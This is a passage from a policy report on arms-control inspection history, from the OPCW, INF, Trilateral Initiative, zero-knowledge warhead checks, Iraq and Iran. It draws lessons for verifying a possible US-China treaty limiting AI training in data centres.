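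Governments may hesitate to request an inspection because they have to submit their information, which could reveal how they obtained it. If the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and the host could claim to be innocent. Milder procedures are also available, and the OPCW has sent teams to Syria, Ukraine and elsewhere under other arrangements. Some members have also not made the practical preparations. By May 2025, 51 had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies they could use.

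The threat alone may have discouraged cheating, but nobody can measure that. The INF Treaty avoided the problem by giving each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections at listed sites. A visit did not imply an accusation, so neither government had to produce evidence or risk embarrassment. An AI treaty would probably get more use out of a quota of ordinary visits than a right that governments are afraid to exercise. It would still need some kind of challenge inspection for undeclared sites.

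### When doubt counts against the host

The main objection to managed access is that the party under suspicion controls what inspectors see. It chooses what to cover, provides the escorts and can use up the inspectors' time. It can also obstruct them while following every rule. Smithson describes an early US inspection to which OPCW inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter. Their American escorts would not lend them one or let them buy one nearby, because it would not have been approved. At another inspection, officials rejected equipment because the inspectors had used a different name for the tape that sealed it.

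Random selection gives inspectors back some control but, like New START's spot checks, can easily miss small-scale cheating. If inspectors may enter five of a site's 20 similar buildings and the host is misusing only one, they have a 25% chance of picking it.

Some of the Chemical Weapons Convention's protective measures would remove the evidence in an AI inspection. Logging off computers, for example, doesn't hinder inspectors looking for nerve agent, but in a data centre it would hide what they came to check. An AI treaty would have to replace that measure with a duty to preserve job logs from the moment of notice and a way to check them without exposing customers or model weights.

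When a host covers items or refuses access, some doubt always remains, and the two sides need to agree on who must resolve it. The Federation of American Scientists quotes one man's view of the early inspections at Votkinsk: "Everything is suspect. It's up to the Soviets to prove otherwise." The Chemical Weapons Convention is more moderate. It gives the host both the right and the duty to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, but it does not treat an unanswered question as proof of a violation.

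A refusal is useful evidence only if an innocent host would probably have agreed. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a locked room contains something forbidden. A guilty host would refuse to open it 90% of the time. An innocent host with real secrets inside might refuse 60% of the time, so a refusal should raise the inspectors' estimate only to about 27%. Now suppose they ask only to look from the doorway with the equipment covered, which guilty hosts would still refuse 90% of the time but innocent hosts only 10%. A refusal should then raise the estimate to about 69%. The figures are invented, but they show why the duty to offer alternatives matters so much, since it takes away the innocent host's reason to refuse.

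Unresolved doubt about a violation should count heavily against a host that rejects a harmless test without offering another, or that alters a site after learning that inspectors are coming. It should count much less if the host offered a test that would probably have revealed the violation, or if the inspectors are asking about something outside the accusation. If no test could detect the violation without exposing the secret, the treaty's design is at fault. Negotiators should try to find such cases before they sign, because during an inspection each side will have a strong motive to blame the other.

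Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the host broke the rules and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. A treaty between the United States and China would have no such body unless they created one. Without it, each government would judge the other's refusals, knowing that the other would soon do the same.

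## How can an instrument confirm a fact without revealing secret data?

Managed access protects a secret by keeping inspectors away from it. This works when the secret is separate from the suspected violation, like the aircraft in the hangar, but sometimes inspectors need to examine the secret itself. Suppose a state promises to dismantle 500 nuclear warheads and delivers 500 sealed containers to the dismantling plant. The state could have filled the containers with scrap and a little plutonium and kept the real weapons. An X-ray of each container would probably reveal the trick, but if the containers held real warheads, the X-ray would reveal their design.

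Even a few details, such as a warhead's explosive power relative to its weight, could help other states improve their own weapons, as Kowitt, Moore and colleagues explain in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, so they could not show their designs to international inspectors even if they wanted to. The American-Soviet treaties mostly avoided the problem by limiting missiles, bombers and launchers instead of warheads.

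Instruments that verify an AI treaty might have to measure secret data, because the traffic between chips that shows what a cluster is doing can also reveal a model's design.

### Measuring as little as possible

The simplest solution is a measurement too crude to reveal much. American inspectors at Votkinsk could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 with only two thin X-ray slices of each canister, because the missiles differed above the first stage.

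At former SS-20 bases where the Soviet Union now kept SS-25s, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the two missiles apart without opening the canisters. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the pattern of neutrons around the nose differed.

Both methods depended on knowing in advance which two objects the inspectors had to tell apart. Nuclear tests were harder to verify because inspectors had to measure a quantity. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it by 1988. They disagreed about how to check the limit, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

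American seismologists estimated the size of Soviet tests from stations outside the Soviet Union. Their error was about a factor of two, so a test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons could look like anything from 75 to 300, as Lamb (1988) explains in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*. A 300-kiloton test had one chance in 40 of appearing legal. Earlier administrations had considered this accuracy adequate, but Ronald Reagan's did not.

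Scientists can also work out the yield from the radioactive products of an explosion. But these products can reveal the bomb's design and performance, and Lamb says that governments do not usually consider this method for treaties. The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave. Engineers bury a cable in a hole about 15 metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and scientists can work out the yield from how fast this happens, according to *Test ban compliance*.

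The two governments decided to try their methods on real explosions in a Joint Verification Experiment. A White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988) describes plans for one test in Nevada in August 1988 and another near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. Scientists from both sides measured the yields on site. In the Los Angeles Times report *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, an American participant said the rock cores from the Soviet site were the first Soviet geological data his side had ever seen.

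A cable that close to a bomb also picks up an electromagnetic pulse from the nuclear reactions. The pulse arrives before the shock wave and can carry information about how the bomb works. The protocol the two governments signed in June 1990 therefore let the testing side use devices that kept such signals out of the visitors' recordings, while the visitors still got the shock-wave data they needed.

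The experiment also showed how one intrusive measurement might reduce the need for others. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone. An explosion of known size lets scientists calibrate seismic methods for a site, and Lamb expected the error of the best methods to fall to a factor of about 1.3 once they were calibrated for the Soviet site.

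AI inspectors could similarly watch one agreed training run closely to learn what power readings to expect from later runs. But an operator can change a cluster's power use much more easily than a bomb-maker can change the rock around a test site.

### Showing only what is on a list

OPCW inspectors may need to check a chemical plant for nerve agents without learning its owner's recipes. Their main instrument separates a sample into its ingredients, breaks up the molecules of each one and records the masses of the fragments. The pattern of masses identifies the chemical. Normally, the operator could identify most of the ingredients. In "blinded" mode, the software compares each pattern with a library of chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention and displays only the matches.

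This lets a company protect its commercial secrets, but inspectors can identify only the chemicals in the library. The convention's lists did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after one was used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. An instrument limited to the old lists would have missed them. An AI verification tool that recognised only known ways of training a model would have the same weakness, and training methods change much faster than nerve agents.

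The owner also has to trust that the software isn't saving the hidden results. A chemical company might accept that risk, but a government is much less likely to when the sample is a nuclear weapon.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, in which the IAEA was to confirm that plutonium from the two countries' dismantled weapons never went back into new ones. Some of the plutonium was still in secret shapes and compositions. *The Trilateral Initiative* is an account by Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project throughout.

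The experts first looked for an instrument that could not extract classified information, but they did not find one. They settled on an information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

Inside the barrier, instruments would check three properties, or attributes, of whatever was in the container:

- whether it contained plutonium
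- whether it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as weapons plutonium does
- whether the mass of plutonium was above a minimum agreed for the site

A gamma-ray detector could answer the first two questions, because each isotope gives off gamma rays of characteristic energies. To check the mass, the experts combined the gamma-ray measurement with a count of neutrons that arrive in bursts, because plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once. The inspectors would see only whether the container passed.

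A pass would not prove that the container held part of a warhead. The parties considered checking that too, but decided it would raise far greater security concerns. Their working standard was to detect a state taking back about 1% of the monitored stock. For 30 tonnes of plutonium, that would be 300 kilograms, enough for several dozen warheads.

Attributes are also easier to fake than a complete match. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides agree on thresholds, the host knows which kinds of cheating will go undetected. If the minimum were two kilograms and a component contained four, the host could remove almost half of the plutonium and still pass. An AI treaty that only checked whether a cluster's traffic was above some threshold would let the cluster's operator cheat in the same way.

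The project's final report found no technical obstacle to IAEA verification, and by November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model agreement. But a separate Russian-American deal on plutonium had already drawn attention away, and the new administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin were less interested. They decided to "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea later put it. Scientists kept working on the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

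According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, Laura Rockwood, who wrote about the project with Shea, thinks it showed that the IAEA could verify classified material without learning secrets. That is probably a fair judgement of the design, but the project ended before either government had to rely on the equipment to check the other's promises.

### The UK-Norway Initiative

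The British and Norwegian specialists who practised inspections on a mock weapon also designed an information barrier together. Norway has promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, so Britain could not share secrets about real ones with it, and they had to work from unclassified information.

Their device used a gamma-ray detector and simple electronics to check for weapons-grade plutonium, then lit a green or red lamp to show the result. For the practice inspection with the mock weapon, they used radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The project showed that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could design and build such a device together. It was weaker evidence that rivals could do the same, because neither partner had a reason to sabotage the device.

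Britain and Norway were doing research and had no disarmament agreement to verify. New START did not need such a device either, because its inspectors counted the warheads on missiles and did not have to follow them to a dismantling plant. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state.

### Why both sides distrust the equipment

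When an inspector measures a warhead through an information barrier, both sides need to trust the equipment. The host needs proof that the device leaks nothing, which is called certification, and the inspector needs proof that its results are genuine, which is called authentication.

It is hard to design a device that inspectors can trust and that also protects the host's secrets. A host that builds the device could rig the green light, while inspectors who build it could hide a memory chip or a transmitter inside. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host will not want the inspectors to take the device home, because it might still hold secret data. But if it stays in the host's country between inspections, the host's technicians can tamper with it.

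Building the device together does not remove these worries. Kowitt and colleagues explain that its chips may have millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to show. A team could examine the circuit board for months and still miss a change inside one chip.

A partial remedy is for the host to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose which one to use. For example, the host could build ten, and the inspectors could pick one to use and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one, there is a 90% chance that it will be among the nine the inspectors take apart. The inspectors never have to examine the device that measured the warhead, so the host can keep it.

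The method also works the other way round. Kowitt and colleagues take one version from Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. The inspectors supply *n* copies, the host takes apart all but two, and the parties use those two interchangeably. The chance that one particular pair survives is:

2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

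For ten copies, this is about 2%. But the formula applies only to cheating that requires both surviving devices. A single rigged device could secretly record the measurement, and if the inspectors had rigged one of the ten copies, it would have a 20% chance of being among the last two.

Random choice also does not help if every copy has the same hidden fault and nobody can find it by taking apart the copies not chosen. The devices therefore need to be simple enough to check. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose chips are larger and better understood.

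Kowitt and colleagues built a detector circuit without digital chips. It has about 500 ordinary, roughly centimetre-sized components and shows its count on a row of lights. Only 15 of the components handle the raw signal from the warhead.

The circuit counts neutrons that have passed through an object. Neutrons of different energies travel at different speeds, so the circuit can select an energy by counting only neutrons that arrive within a few millionths of a second of an agreed time. The team compared a time window in which uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium useful for bombs, absorbs many neutrons with one in which it absorbs few. They also put a uranium foil in the beam. In a real inspection, only the host would know the foil's thickness, so the inspectors could not work out how much of the absorption came from the warhead.

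The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a gap about six times the measurement error. Both were thin plates, not warhead parts. The team has not yet tested fakes with the wrong shape, and did not work out how the two sides would authenticate the detector, cables and neutron source.

### Detectors that already hold most of the count

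*A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed avoiding the secret measurement altogether. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a container holds the same kind of object as a warhead the inspectors already trust, such as one they picked at random from a missile on duty.

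The method uses detectors without electronics. Each is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when fast neutrons hit them. The tubes stand behind the warhead in a neutron beam. A dense part of the warhead blocks more neutrons, so the tube behind it gets fewer bubbles. Together, the bubble counts would give inspectors a rough picture of the warhead, which they must not have.

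The host therefore puts some bubbles in each tube beforehand. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, simulated an agreed total of 1,000 bubbles, about as many as a tube would collect with nothing in front of it. Where a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 300 bubbles, the host preloads the tube with 700. Where it lets through enough for 600, the host preloads 400. After the measurement, every tube should contain about 1,000 bubbles, a number the inspectors already knew.

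Suppose the host presents a fake that lets through 450 bubbles at the first position instead of 300. An honest preload would give a total of 1,150. Normal random variation is about 32 bubbles, so the inspectors would notice. The host might try to hide the fake by preparing one tube with only 550 bubbles. But it has to bring two tubes for that position, and the inspectors decide which goes behind the trusted warhead and which behind the suspect object.

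| What the host and inspectors do | Total behind the trusted warhead | Total behind the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Host preloads 700 in both tubes | 700 + 300 = 1,000 | 700 + 450 = 1,150 |
| Host preloads 700 and 550, and the inspectors choose as it hopes | 700 + 300 = 1,000 | 550 + 450 = 1,000 |
| Host preloads 700 and 550, and the inspectors choose the other way | 550 + 300 = 850 | 700 + 450 = 1,150 |

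The host therefore has a 50% chance of cheating undetected in one test. If the inspectors repeat the test five times with fresh tubes, that chance falls to 1 in 32, or about 3%.

The random variation must not reveal the secret either. If every preload at the first position were exactly 700, only the 300 new bubbles would vary, so the total would vary by about 17 instead of 32. An inspector who saw enough results could calculate the secret 300 from this smaller variation. The preloads therefore need the natural variation that comes from exposing the tubes to neutrons.

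The proof protects the host's secrets only if the host is honest. If the object is a fake, the totals are no longer flat, and the inspectors learn something about how it differs from the real weapon. This gives the host another reason not to cheat.

### Objections and experiments

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the idea in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They thought the inspectors' last-minute choice could be useful with any detector. Their main objection was that the test shows only that objects are alike, so a host could present a hundred identical empty containers and pass every time. The inspectors therefore need a trusted warhead for comparison at each test, and have to guard it between inspections.

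An honest host could also leak secrets by accident. If a container were slightly out of position, the outlines of the parts inside would show up as tubes with too many or too few bubbles. If the neutron source stopped early, the preloads would be partly exposed. Small errors like these could accumulate over many tests. The panel suggested shuffling the tubes before anyone counts the bubbles, so the inspectors would see that something was wrong but not where.

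In the first physical test, reported in 2016 in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues arranged aluminium and steel cubes in front of seven tubes. The genuine arrangement passed. The test clearly exposed three fakes, including one with a single steel cube missing. The evidence against a fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was much weaker, since a genuine object would produce that result by chance about 1% of the time. The experiment used one beam energy, one orientation and no nuclear material.

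Other groups have instead hidden the data with a foil like the one Kowitt and colleagues used. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) used gamma rays to tell stand-ins for genuine warheads from fakes. Engel and Danagoulian used neutrons and found that the method could detect changes in material and shape. Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a zero-knowledge scheme in 2025, so Chinese nuclear scientists are already familiar with the idea.

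Hiding most of the data in each reading may not protect a secret if inspectors can take many readings. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, simulated an X-ray detector that gives one number per reading. From 1,030 slightly noisy readings, they reconstructed simple objects made of two or three nested shells. They left out the foil that would protect a real measurement and assumed the objects were spherical, so they did not break a working system. But their result is a good reason for a treaty to limit the number of readings as well as their content.

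### From warheads to data centres

Some of this is easier with digital files than with warheads. Two warheads of the same type differ slightly, and every measurement has errors, but a copy of a digital file is exact. Inspectors can compare two models with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. If the hash of the model in service matches the hash of the model they tested, the two models are the same, and nobody has to hand over the weights.

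The Sandia panel's objection still applies, because the hash provides no evidence that the tested model was the one that mattered. A company could submit a weak model for testing and withhold a stronger one, just as a state could offer identical empty containers.

Cryptographers have also applied zero-knowledge methods to declarations. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype that would let a state prove that its warhead records obey a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational data. Similar methods could check a confidential list of chips, and researchers are trying to use them to prove facts about training runs. But a proof about records cannot show that a warhead or chip is where the records say it is.

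The hardest case is a device that monitors what chips are doing. Inspectors could attach a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable without altering it, and pass the copy through an information barrier that reports only whether the traffic looks like a large training run. A fast data-centre cable carries hundreds of billions of bits a second, far more than a circuit of 500 simple components could analyse, so the barrier would need powerful chips. These are very hard to authenticate, and one of the two rivals might have designed them.

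Baker considers secure, privacy-preserving ways to check AI hardware one of the main preparations a treaty would need. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that audits able to rule out serious deception by an AI company are not yet technically feasible. Picking devices at random from a large batch would help, because monitoring equipment is much cheaper to duplicate than a warhead.

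Even a perfect barrier could reveal too much by reporting too often. If it reported once an hour whether a cluster was training, inspectors would receive 8,760 reports a year. A rival could use these to see when the owner started and stopped each run, and perhaps to guess when the owner's next model would be ready. Monthly reports would reveal much less and would still detect a three-month training run, provided that the barrier monitored the whole month and the host could not predict or influence what it reported.

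## When has secrecy, or fear of spying, defeated inspection?

Managed access and information barriers can help only if the host lets inspectors in. Several governments have refused or ended inspections, saying they had secrets to protect. Some were hiding a violation, some had good reason to think the inspectors were spying, and in Iraq both were true.

### Visits to germ laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded a huge secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian developer of drugs and vaccines. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme.

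American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, later moved to the United States and wrote in a memoir that the hosts planned to use up the visitors' time with long meals and speeches. He also recalled that anyone who wanted to enter certain laboratories would first have to spend days in quarantine. The quarantine rule was a clever obstacle because a real plague laboratory might have one.

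In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed. That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit each other's biological sites, civilian ones first and then military ones. Western teams visited more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams went to three sites in the United States and one in Britain. One was a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to fill bombs with anthrax, so Pfizer had to answer questions about a weapons programme it had never run.

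The military visits never took place. The three governments could not agree on the rules, partly because Russia also wanted to see American military laboratories in other countries. Reciprocity had made the missile treaties easier to defend in Moscow, but here it let Russia stall by answering each request with a demand of its own, even though the main doubt was about Russia's compliance. The American laboratories did have secrets, but Russia was mostly hiding evidence of a past violation, and perhaps of a continuing one.

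### Washington rejects the protocol

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add verification. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their biodefence laboratories, vaccine plants and some other sites. They would also have had to accept investigations of suspected violations and routine visits in which the host decided how much to show.

The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that it would not improve verification and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits because competitors might learn a good deal from seeing a plant's strains and equipment.

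The commercial objection looks weaker than the other two. Britain and Germany also had large drug industries, and they supported the protocol.

Six weeks later, *The New York Times* showed that the biodefence objection was genuine. It reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce a Russian anthrax strain that might defeat vaccines. American officials said the work was all defensive, but the government had left the projects out of its annual reports to other members. Inspectors who came across them would have had trouble telling whether they were defensive.

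Mahley's claim that the protocol would catch few cheats was also reasonable. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* explains that weapons work often looks the same as legitimate research, and that staff can clean a laboratory quickly. But Washington had pressed for weaker visits during the talks, which made it easier to call the result ineffective.

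### The working group in December 2026

Members did not return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. By the end of its August 2026 session, the treaty's secretariat counted 93.5% of the draft report as agreed or nearly agreed, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The report would recommend a new group, open to all members, to discuss compliance and verification. Before the last day, delegates were still arguing about what that group could discuss and whether its proposals could be legally binding, according to CBW Events' *Some progress in clusters* (2026). On the last day they agreed on nearly all of the group's list of topics.

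UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the final session for 7 to 11 December 2026. The hardest remaining dispute is over export controls on biological materials and equipment. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) calls these controls deeply contested. Italy's ambassador warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

Even if the group succeeds in December, that would not produce any inspectors. Its report goes to a review conference in 2027, and CBW Events (2025) expected substantive negotiations only after the following review conference, in about 2032, sixty years after states signed the convention.

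Members send each other voluntary annual reports. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, 113 states submitted one in the latest count, and 74 of them restricted who could read it. In September 2025 Donald Trump proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the convention. A system trained only on public reports would mostly scrutinise the states that had chosen to make theirs public.

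### Iraq and the palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check everything except the nuclear work, which it assigned to the IAEA. Having just lost the war, Iraq had little say in the rules.

Iraq hid its biological weapons from UNSCOM for four years. Its main germ plant, Al Hakam, officially made animal feed, and the fermenters there could have made either feed or germs. UNSCOM found evidence against this story by asking foreign suppliers what they had sold. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, while its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin.

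Iraq also kept inspectors out of buildings on grounds of sovereignty. In July 1992 a team waited outside the Agriculture Ministry for more than two weeks. Iraq then admitted inspectors from countries that had not fought against it. They found nothing, but Iraqi officials had had plenty of time to remove any files.

In 1996 UNSCOM agreed to special rules for inspecting "sensitive" sites, such as the offices of the security services. Four inspectors would go in first, with a senior Iraqi official present. Iraq then claimed that another category, "presidential" sites, was closed to inspectors altogether.

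In February 1998, as American forces prepared to bomb Iraq, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and negotiated access to eight presidential sites, which covered about 31 square kilometres and contained about a thousand buildings. Senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors to ensure they respected Iraq's dignity. The visits began a month later. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy head, reported that Iraq had cleared the sites out, and that those outside Baghdad had no documents or computers. The diplomats' presence may have made the visits acceptable to Iraq, but because Iraq had a month's notice, the visits provided almost no useful evidence.

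### Spying through the inspectors

Iraq stopped cooperating later that year. UNSCOM's staff left on 16 December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The military analyst William Arkin counted 100 targets. Of these, 49 belonged to the regime itself, including its palaces, guards and security services, and only 13 had links to banned weapons or missiles.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. UNSCOM had a good reason to eavesdrop, because it wanted to hear Iraqi officials arranging to hide things, and it relied on American, British and Israeli help. But the security units that hid documents also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the same recordings that helped inspectors could help someone who wanted to kill him.

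That March, *The Washington Post* described a separate operation in which American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the relay stations that carried pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. The equipment picked up Iraqi military communications, and the US government had not told UNSCOM's leaders about it. Most inspectors were also on loan from governments that paid their salaries, which raises the question of who should employ inspectors.

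Iraq's secrecy began as cover for a violation. By 1998 it was probably protecting the regime more than any weapons, since American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in the early 1990s. Inspectors who were refused entry to a palace could not tell whether Iraq was hiding weapons or protecting the regime.

The Iraq case makes it reasonable for later hosts to fear inspection. A government hid a listening device in verification equipment and then bombed the host, including places that inspectors had asked to see. A Chinese or Russian security official can cite Iraq without exaggerating, and so could an American one if the inspectors were Chinese.

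### Parchin

Parchin is a large military complex near Tehran. The IAEA suspected that Iran had used a building there for explosives tests related to nuclear weapons, and in early 2012 it asked to visit. Iran refused for more than three years, while satellite images showed it demolishing structures, removing soil and laying new asphalt.

Iran and the agency reached an arrangement in July 2015, alongside Iran's nuclear deal with six world powers. Iranian technicians took the samples while the agency monitored them, reportedly by video. Critics said this let a suspect collect the evidence. The agency said it could vouch for the samples. That is plausible, because a technician on camera who uses the agency's materials and follows its instructions has few chances to cheat. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, then entered the building and found it empty, with signs of recent renovation.

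The laboratories found two particles of processed uranium, too few to prove anything. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran's work at Parchin since 2012 had "seriously undermined" verification there. The sampling method was a workable form of managed access, but it came three years late. Iran was probably using secrecy as an excuse, since protecting a military site does not normally require digging up the soil around the one building that inspectors want to see.

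### Iran after the bombing

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran's parliament then passed a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA and required the Supreme National Security Council to approve inspections. Iranian officials accused the agency of passing information to Israel. No public evidence shows that inspection data guided the strikes, and Israel's intelligence services had other sources. But the attackers hit plants that Iran had declared and the agency had inspected.

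Declaring a site can turn out badly. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that June, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. That June, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under an interim deal, but Washington and Tehran had contradicted each other about it the day before, according to NPR's *IAEA chief says inspectors will visit nuclear sites under Iran-U.S. interim deal* (2026). The visits did not happen. In August, Iran's atomic energy chief demanded an agreed protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, state-run Press TV reported in *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of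 attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action the Council takes up (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In mid-November Grossi told the board that the only inspections in the last quarter had been at the Bushehr power reactor (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but they have not seen Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs, since the strikes of June 2025.

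Iran has good reason to fear attack. In its latest refusal, it cited public threats by the American president, the Associated Press reports, and a letter to the agency mentions the $20 million reward that Washington has offered for information on the nuclear programme. An honest account of where the uranium is would also give targets to the air forces that bombed Iran. This is an unusually stark case of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

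Iran is also using access as a bargaining chip. The Arms Control Association quotes President Masoud Pezeshkian as willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran's ambassador called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", while the Western powers cite Grossi as saying that no technical obstacle remains. The bombing gave Iran a real reason to refuse access, and made it harder to tell whether it had others.

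### Which causes apply to data centres

Sites with an innocent explanation defeated inspectors in both Russia and Iraq. Activity inside a data centre is also hard to judge, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. But frontier training needs far more equipment than a germ weapon, which can start from a vial in a small room. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a 2030 training run might use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power. He accepts that spreading training over many sites would weaken the comparison between data centres and nuclear plants.

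The Al Hakam case also suggests that inspectors can use a supplier's sales records to expose a false story. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the items that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Checking sales records would work for Nvidia chips that reach China, but much less well for Chinese chips, because their makers answer to the state under inspection.

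Industry opposition is a risk for AI too, perhaps a greater one, because one leak could give away a company's whole product. But American chemical companies helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied for it, partly because its inspection rules protected their secrets and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. AI negotiators would have to win over only a handful of companies, but each would have far more political influence than a typical drug company.

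AI verification would face almost the same danger of inspectors also working for a foreign government. A network tap in a data centre would closely resemble UNSCOM's camera relays, since it is foreign equipment that stays on site, handles communications and sends reports abroad. The missile treaties dealt with this danger openly. Their inspectors worked for the rival government, so hosts assumed that they were spies and decided in advance what they could see. UNSCOM was more vulnerable because its authority depended on being neutral.

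Inspection data could guide an attack on a data centre, but the addresses of the largest ones are mostly public. The sensitive details are the power feeds, the cooling, the network layout and which halls serve the military. Between the United States and China, sabotage through software is a more realistic threat than bombing, which would risk nuclear war. A smaller country that hosted a large cluster would have more reason to fear being bombed, as Iran was. An attack might also achieve less than intended, because a copy of the model weights could survive elsewhere, as Iran's uranium may have done.

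India and Pakistan dealt with this fear directly in a 1988 agreement, in which each promised not to attack the other's nuclear installations. Every January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of these installations with their coordinates. Nobody verifies the lists, and each government decides which sites to include. But the agreement protects only listed sites, which gives both governments a reason to declare them.

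## What foreign inspection has China accepted?

China has accepted some foreign inspection despite its secrecy laws. Foreign inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants since the late 1990s, and since 2022 American regulators have read audit files on Chinese state-owned companies that Beijing had withheld for more than a decade. China has been much less willing to accept inspections that start with an accusation or involve its military.

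### Chemical plants and abandoned shells

China had received 710 on-site inspections by the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, by March 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). The total at the end of 2016 was 467. The pace rose from about 24 inspections a year up to then to about 29 a year afterward, even though the pandemic interrupted travel and China tightened its secrecy law after 2016.

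Most OPCW inspections in China are routine. The OPCW picks plants from a list that the host country has declared, and a visit does not imply suspicion of wrongdoing. In 2016 its inspectors made 39 visits to China, 28 of them to industrial sites. They took and analysed samples on one visit. Twenty of the 28 industrial visits were to plants in the two lower-risk categories, the most the Chemical Weapons Convention allows in any one country each year for those categories.

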